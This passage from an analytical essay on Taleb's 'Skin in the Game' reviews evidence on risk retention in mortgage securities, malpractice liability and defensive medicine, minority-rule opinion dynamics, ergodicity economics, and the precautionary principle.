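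In *Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?*, Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani (2019) examined what happened when the specialists passed on their first-loss slices. They could do this without other investors noticing by using collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), the kind of security on which Citigroup lost heavily. The more they passed on, the more likely the supposedly safer slices were to default. The effect came entirely from slices sold within 12 months of the original deal to CDOs, which were often affiliated with the specialists.

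The specialists might simply have unloaded deals they already knew were bad. To account for this, Ashcraft and colleagues used the fact that some first-loss investors had easier access to this kind of funding than others, for reasons unrelated to the quality of a particular deal. The result held. It supports Taleb on incentives and also shows that, in practice, his portfolio test requires outsiders to be able to see the stake for as long as the risk lasts.

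After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required sponsors to keep at least 5% of the risk, though in commercial mortgages specialists could hold it for them. About 60% of that market was exempt, so Furfine could compare how exempt and covered loans changed when the rule took effect. Covered loans became safer. Their ratio of loan to property value was 3.6 percentage points lower, and they ran into trouble less often than their visible features would predict. But borrowers paid about 0.47 percentage points more in interest, or $47,000 a year on a loan of $10 million. Holmström's theory would suggest some such cost when the agent has to bear more risk.

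Exposure can also improve how a lender handles a loan that has gone bad. According to *The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior*, home loans in which the originating bank had kept a stake spent 12 fewer months in arrears, and the share of money recovered after default was 11 percentage points higher. For an average pool of loans, the total saving was about €1.75 million a year.

But more exposure is not always better. In *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?*, Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues (2025) studied securities backed by short-term loans on commercial buildings under renovation or seeking tenants. Sponsors keep an average of about 18% of the financing, far above the legal minimum, including every first-loss slice. If the loans deteriorate enough to fail certain tests, cash that would have gone to the sponsor goes to holders of the safer slices. The sponsor therefore has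 a reason to postpone a new valuation that would reveal the damage.

Broxterman and colleagues found that sponsors who also controlled the firms managing the loans changed the terms of troubled loans more often, bought more of them back at full face value, and reported fewer defaults. The buybacks are partly what Taleb would want, since the sponsor takes over the loss. But changing the terms to delay defaults keeps money flowing to the sponsor while the other investors' protection shrinks, and it makes the loans look healthier than they are. A stake in the losses therefore gives its owner a motive to hide them as well as to prevent them. In completed deals, the sponsors' own slices beat the American stock market by an average of 24% between 2013 and 2025. It remains uncertain whether sponsors will absorb losses as reliably in a severe downturn.

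### Doctors who cannot be sued

Medicine offers a test of personal liability outside finance. Active-duty members of the US armed forces can't sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their dependents can, and so can anyone treated in a civilian hospital. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared the care these groups received. They also used the closure of military hospitals, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health.

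Frakes and Gruber found "suggestive" evidence that spending on hospital care was 5% lower when patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to the patients. Much of the difference appears to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to an interview about the study, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*. A doctor who fears a lawsuit has reason to order a test that is unlikely to help, because it will look good in court and the patient or insurer pays for it.

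Liability can also lead doctors to do less. MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* describes a later study of childbirth in which Gruber and Frakes found that doctors with immunity performed about 4% more caesarean sections. An operation that goes wrong can bring a lawsuit, so doctors who can be sued may operate less. In both cases the doctor responds to the risk of being blamed, which is only loosely related to the patient's risk.

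Liability may still be useful despite these results. Doctors with legal immunity still have reputations and consciences, and the filter might remove a few dangerous doctors without much effect on average results. Taleb anticipates part of the problem in his first chapter, where he complains that the medical system pushes doctors to move risk from themselves to their patients, and from the present to the future. His remedy therefore depends on people being unable to protect themselves at the expense of those they serve. Hammurabi's law met this condition more easily than medical liability does, because a builder could do little to protect himself except build a sound house.

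### Interested advice and the book's critics

Exposure may bias advice too. Someone who owns a company's shares and recommends them may be trying to raise their price. Taleb prefers this conflict of interest to having financial journalists whose employers forbid them to own what they write about. He thinks these journalists play safe by repeating one another because they have nothing to lose from being wrong. He accepts conflicts of interest as long as the adviser would suffer from bad advice.

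That condition is stricter than it sounds, because an owner who sells as soon as his readers have bought can profit from advice that ruins them. Some roles also call for disinterest, and nobody would trust a judge more for having money on one side of a case. But a judge can still lose something by judging badly, such as a good reputation, and Taleb's principle is more plausible if it is read as requiring a stake in being right rather than in a particular verdict.

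The Economist's *Nassim Taleb explains the power of "skin in the game"* (2018) used the principle to criticise Taleb himself. Taleb condemns Western politicians for intervening in Libya, but he has never run for office or had to carry out a policy. The people with most at stake were the citizens of Benghazi, whom government forces might have slaughtered if NATO had stayed away. Failing to intervene in Rwanda also had consequences.

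The objection exposes an assumption in the book. A foreign commentator who argues against a rescue is as safe from the consequences of that advice as one who argues for a war, yet Taleb directs nearly all his criticism at those who act. His reason, in a passage that Kling quotes, is that "we know with much more clarity what is bad than what is good". This justifies a presumption against remaking other countries. It is less help when the alternative to intervening is letting a massacre happen, because the massacre is clearly bad.

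Taleb applies the principle to his critics. In *Reviewing the Reviewers*, he accuses the reviewers for The Economist, the Guardian and the Financial Times of misreading the book. He argues that reviewers used to write without accountability but now have skin in the game because an author can expose their mistakes in public. He adds that posting his comments "deterred other reviewers". If so, the threat of exposure may have stopped some careless reviews, but it also gave careful critics who expected a public quarrel a reason to stay silent.

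## The 2018 book: stubborn minorities, and ruin as distinct from ordinary risk

*Skin in the Game* also contains two arguments that are less about blame. Taleb's minority rule holds that a small group that refuses to compromise can determine the choice of a large group that does not mind. He also argues that some risks are not worth taking, however large the possible gain, because they can lead to ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. The argument about ruin fills the last chapter, "The Logic of Risk-Taking". On the podcast Talks at Google (2019), he advised people who dislike reading to read that chapter and skip the rest.

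### How a few refusers choose the menu

Suppose a caterer is feeding a party that includes a few Muslims who eat only halal meat. The other guests can eat halal meat too, and most don't mind how the butcher slaughtered the animal. If halal meat costs about the same as other meat, it is easier to serve it to everyone. Kosher food can spread the same way. *The Most Intolerant Wins* (2018), a blog post on Taleb's chapter, gives the example of airlines that stopped serving peanuts because a few passengers are severely allergic and the rest can do without.

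The effect grows as groups combine. If a share p of people refuse ordinary food and chance sorts everyone into groups of four, the share of groups with at least one refuser is

1 − (1 − p)⁴.

When 4% of people refuse, 15% of groups of four eat the restricted menu. If these groups then meet in fours, and one restricted group is again enough to decide the menu, the share rises to 48%. Two more rounds raise it to 93% and then to over 99.9%. The result depends heavily on how the refusers are spread out.

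| People eating together | Refusers scattered at random | Refusers in families of four, families mixed at random | Refusers living apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 4% | 4% |
| 16 | 48% | 15% | 4% |
| 64 | 93% | 48% | 4% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 93% | 4% |

Families that share a religion usually share a diet, so the middle column is more realistic than the first. The arrangement there delays the spread by only one step, whereas complete separation prevents it.

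Taleb says that a minority of 3 or 4% can be enough to make everyone else submit. That figure can't come from the veto, because the veto has no threshold. If only one person in 10,000 refuses, the restricted menu still reaches more than 99% of groups, but it takes eight steps instead of four.

If the restricted menu costs more than the ordinary one, serving it to everyone saves money only when enough guests refuse the ordinary one. Suppose halal meat adds 20 cents to every guest's meal, and cooking a separate meal for a guest who eats only halal meat adds $5. A single halal menu is then cheaper only when such guests make up more than 4% of the total. If halal meat adds $1, the threshold is 20%. The rule also works only if everyone else is flexible. Many observant Sikhs refuse halal meat, so a caterer with both Muslim and Sikh guests may have to cook two meat dishes or none.

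### When the majority does mind

The physicist Serge Galam has modelled groups in which people on both sides have opinions. In *Minority Opinion Spreading in Random Geometry*, people discuss a reform in small groups and adopt the view of the local majority. A tied group keeps the status quo, so if six people split three to three, all six end up opposing the reform. Because ties favour the opponents, they can start as just over 26% of the population and win everyone over through repeated meetings, even though none of them is stubborn.

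Galam and Jacobs (2007), in *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*, studied groups of three, where ties are impossible, and added people who never change their minds. If all of these inflexible people are on one side and make up a share x of the population, that side's support p changes after each round to

−2p³ + (3 + x)p² − 2xp + x.

The inflexible side always wins eventually if it makes up more than 3 − 2√2, or about 17%, of the population. At 20%, it needs 15 rounds to gain a majority. But in this model, support for an inflexible 4% settles at about 4.2%, unless that side starts with enough flexible supporters to bring its total to nearly 48%.

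Stubborn opponents weaken the effect further. Galam and Jacobs found that when each side has the same share of inflexible people, up to 25%, the initial majority wins again. But if one side has 17% and the other 15%, the first can win with just over 47% initial support, and a lead of about 5.5 points in inflexible people guarantees its victory.

Damon Centola and colleagues tested the idea on real people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They put participants in online groups of 20 to 30 and repeatedly paired them to name a face in a photograph. Partners earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers brought in confederates who always used a different one. The new name took over when confederates made up about a quarter of the group, but smaller minorities failed. A participant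 who switched too early would have mismatched most partners and lost money, whereas a guest who eats halal meat loses nothing.

This matters when the rule is applied to politics. *'Skin in the Game' by Nassim Nicholas Taleb* (2020), a book review, repeats the argument that a tolerant society can't tolerate a movement like Nazism, because even a small intolerant minority can overrun that society. There may be good reasons to restrict such movements, but the catering example doesn't provide one. People who would accept a halal dinner would still object to losing their rights, so a few extremists would need many others to join them or give way.

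The minority rule is also only loosely connected with skin in the game. The same review describes the passionate minority as "typically with skin in the game", and an allergic passenger does have a lot to lose. But that passenger is avoiding harm to himself, whereas skin in the game means bearing the consequences of a decision that might harm others. The review's other example is an old woman who gets a small town's laws changed by complaining regularly, and she may lose nothing but time by doing so. Advisor Perspectives' *Why Nassim Taleb Thinks Leaders Make Poor Decisions* (2018) introduces the chapter as an account of "why we are ruled by the most easily offended", and people can take offence without risking much. Someone who loses nothing by refusing, and leaves others to bear the consequences, has little skin in the game but can still get his way by the same means.

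### A hundred gamblers and one gambler

Ruin is closer to the book's main subject. Taleb begins with a thought experiment, part of which appears in The Currency's *To reach your investing potential do these four things*. A hundred people go to a casino and each gamble a set amount. Their average return can be calculated from the money they have left. If each has a 1% chance of losing everything, about one will go bust, and the others can keep playing.

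Now suppose one person gambles for 100 days with the same daily risk. If he goes bust on day 28, he won't play on day 29. His chance of lasting all 100 days is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The group's average return is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to him if he keeps playing.

A process is ergodic if the average over many people at one time equals the average for one person over a long time. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) describes this equality as the exception in real-world systems, although many statistical methods assume it.

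Taleb gives the example of playing Russian roulette for $1 million. With one bullet in six chambers, a player has an 83% chance of winning, so the average prize is about $833,000. His chance of surviving six games is about 33%, and his chance of surviving 24 is just over 1%.

The example is less damaging to ordinary decision theory than it looks, because the $833,000 average values death at zero, as though the loser went home without the money. If a player considers his death worse than losing $5 million, the average for even one game is negative, and he should refuse to play. Repetition makes the game worse, but the original mistake was to leave the harm of dying out of the average.

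Taleb is not against risk in general. In the Google talk he told his audience to take all the risks they want as long as they are "there tomorrow". An investor who loses half his money can recover by doubling what is left, though that is hard. Volatility, the size of the ups and downs, is also different from ruin. Daily swings in a share price won't bankrupt someone who has invested only what he can spare, while a single crash may bankrupt an option seller with a smooth record.

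### Growth over time and the economists' reply

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, by the physicists Peters and Gell-Mann (2014; journal version 2016), builds a theory of choice on the difference between the two averages. In their example, a fair coin multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average result is a gain of 5% per toss. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per toss.

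After 100 tosses, players who started with $100 have an average of about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the high average. Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that a person should maximize the growth of wealth over time. This means maximizing the average change in the logarithm of wealth when gains and losses are proportional to wealth, and the average change in wealth itself when they are fixed sums.

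Economists reply that they already had an answer in expected utility theory. In this theory, a person chooses the option with the highest average utility, a measure of how much each outcome is worth to that person. The economist Roger Farmer argues in *The Peters Paradox* that the gap between the typical and average player is Jensen's inequality, the familiar mathematical fact that the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would refuse to stake everything on each toss.

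Such a person would still bet on the coin, because it can enrich or impoverish him depending on how much of his wealth he stakes. Farmer points to the rule that John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, which is to stake a fixed fraction of wealth on each toss. For this coin, the best fraction is a quarter. A typical player who stakes that much gains about 0.6% per toss and has about 500 times his original money after 1,000 tosses.

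Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, add that expected utility theory makes no assumption about averages over time. It applies to a single choice by one person, who only has to weigh outcomes that may never happen. In their example, maximizing growth leads to an absurd choice. A person with $10,000 must go through three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides his wealth by 1,000 each round and leaves him with less than a cent. Process B multiplies it by ten with a probability of 99.99% each round and otherwise wipes out practically all of it. More than 99.9% of the time, B leaves him with $10 million, but its rare loss is so extreme that A has the higher average growth rate.

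This is a good objection to growth as a universal goal, but Taleb can accept it. A person who puts survival first would also choose B, because A is certain to ruin him. Peters and Gell-Mann say their methods aren't designed for a bet after which the player dies, so Russian roulette needs a separate argument.

Peters has also cited an experiment by Meder and colleagues as evidence that people adapt to the way their wealth grows. As Doctor and colleagues describe it, participants began with about $150 and made 312 choices between even-chance gambles. In one condition the gambles added or subtracted money, and in the other they multiplied the participant's total. People were more cautious when the gambles multiplied their total. Doctor and colleagues suggest that participants may instead have been reacting to uncertainty about their chances, because only ten randomly chosen rounds counted towards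 the final payment and repeated multiplication is hard to judge.

Later work has not settled the dispute. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Peters and Alexander Adamou claimed that anyone who maximizes expected utility is "guaranteed" to lose utility over time, unless the utility function matches the way wealth grows. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, casts doubt on this with an investment problem. An investor divides his money between a safe asset and shares whose average return exceeds the safe rate by m, with volatility σ. To maximize growth, he should put m/σ² of his wealth in shares. Expected utility theory gives m/(γσ²), where γ measures his dislike of risk, so the two fractions are equal when γ is 1.

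If shares return 5 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 20%, an investor following the growth rule puts 125% of his wealth in shares. He has to borrow to do this, so the strategy is not cautious. An investor with a γ of 3 holds 42% in shares, and his wealth still grows, but more slowly. Toda mainly objects that the growth theory yields few testable predictions and can't solve an ordinary problem such as how much to save for retirement.

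Bouchaud and Farmer, in *Self-fulfilling prophecies, quasi-non-ergodicity and wealth inequality*, reject part of Peters' critique but connect extreme wealth inequality with a failure of ergodicity. Taleb's practical advice doesn't depend on who is right, because nobody in this debate recommends staking everything on every toss.

### Does ruin rule out cost-benefit analysis?

In Taleb's ranking of ruin, a person's death matters less than the loss of a community, which matters less than the end of humanity or the natural world. Individuals die anyway, while humanity might last indefinitely, so risking one's life to protect others can be both brave and prudent.

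In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) turn this ranking into a rule for public policy. If an action may cause severe harm to the public on a global scale, its supporters must show with near-certainty that it is safe. Taleb and colleagues restrict the rule to harm that can spread through a whole system and can't be reversed. They exclude small-scale nuclear power and vaccination because any damage would stay local, but include genetically modified crops because these can spread through cross-breeding and farmers plant them over huge areas.

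They argue that repeated risks of ruin add up. A 1-in-10,000 risk looks negligible, but someone who takes it 10,000 times has only a 37% chance of surviving, and someone who keeps taking it will eventually be ruined if the risk stays the same. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves each time, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. A society that learns quickly enough from near misses is therefore not certain to be ruined, though it can't learn from ruin itself.

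Taleb and colleagues go further and treat the harm from total ruin as infinite, because it lasts forever. Any chance of ruin, however small, then outweighs every finite benefit, so cost-benefit analysis no longer works. But this reasoning gives no grounds for preferring a 1-in-a-trillion risk of ruin to a 1-in-10 risk, since both are infinitely bad. It also doesn't help when inaction is dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids might fail catastrophically, but going without one could also lead to catastrophe.

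Taleb and his colleagues don't follow the argument this far in practice. They treat some risks as "practically of probability zero" because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations, so their decision still depends on probability. They dismiss the risk of famine without modified crops as a distraction, and compare growing the crops to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. Yet their case that modified crops could cause total ruin is thin. They show how a gene or a crop failure might spread, and cite the Irish potato famine as a warning about relying on a single crop, but that famine, though terrible, did not irreversibly destroy a whole system.

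Cost-benefit analysis can account for repeated risk without treating any harm as infinite. Suppose humanity faces a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, so its expected future is 10,000 years. A technology that doubles this risk halves the expected future to 5,000 years, so it would have to make each year at least twice as good to be worth having. If the technology instead adds a yearly risk of only 1 in 10 million, it shortens the expected future by about ten years, and making each year 10% better would more than make up for that.

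Taleb's better argument is that we may not know which of these risks is the real one. In the second case, a one-in-ten chance that the technology's true yearly risk is 1 in 100 would reverse the answer. Taleb and colleagues make the same point about climate change: people who distrust climate models should be more cautious about emissions, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. This is a strong reason for caution about dangers that can spread, but it changes the estimates in a cost-benefit analysis and doesn't show that the analysis is useless.

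### More harm than anyone can pay for

Ruin also limits what skin in the game can do, because a person can lose only what he has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed how people who can't pay for all the harm they may cause have too little reason to be careful and too much reason to take up dangerous activities. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, since it would partly cover harm they would never have paid for.

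Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets could cause an accident costing $100 million. Spending $50,000 on safety would lower the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. This would save society $500,000 on average but save the firm only $5,000, because it can't lose more than its $1 million. The firm won't spend the money, even though the law holds it liable for all the damage.

Threatening the owner's life doesn't solve the problem when the possible harm is large enough. Suppose someone would accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in return for a fortune. If losing the gamble would also kill everyone else, he would be as exposed as any of his victims, but he might still take it. For a population of eight billion, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths. The filter doesn't help either, because the loss that removed him would also kill everyone he might have harmed next.

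Taleb and Sandis saw part of this difficulty in 2014, when they wrote that where there are systemic risks, "some decisions should never be taken by a certain class of people", whatever those people stand to lose. Where nobody can enforce skin in the game, they proposed changing the system so that mistakes do less damage. Taleb, Read and colleagues likewise recommend barriers that stop a local failure from spreading.

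Both remedies need someone to decide which risks are systemic and who is barred from taking them. That job would probably fall to regulators, who, as Taleb complains, lose nothing when their rules fail.
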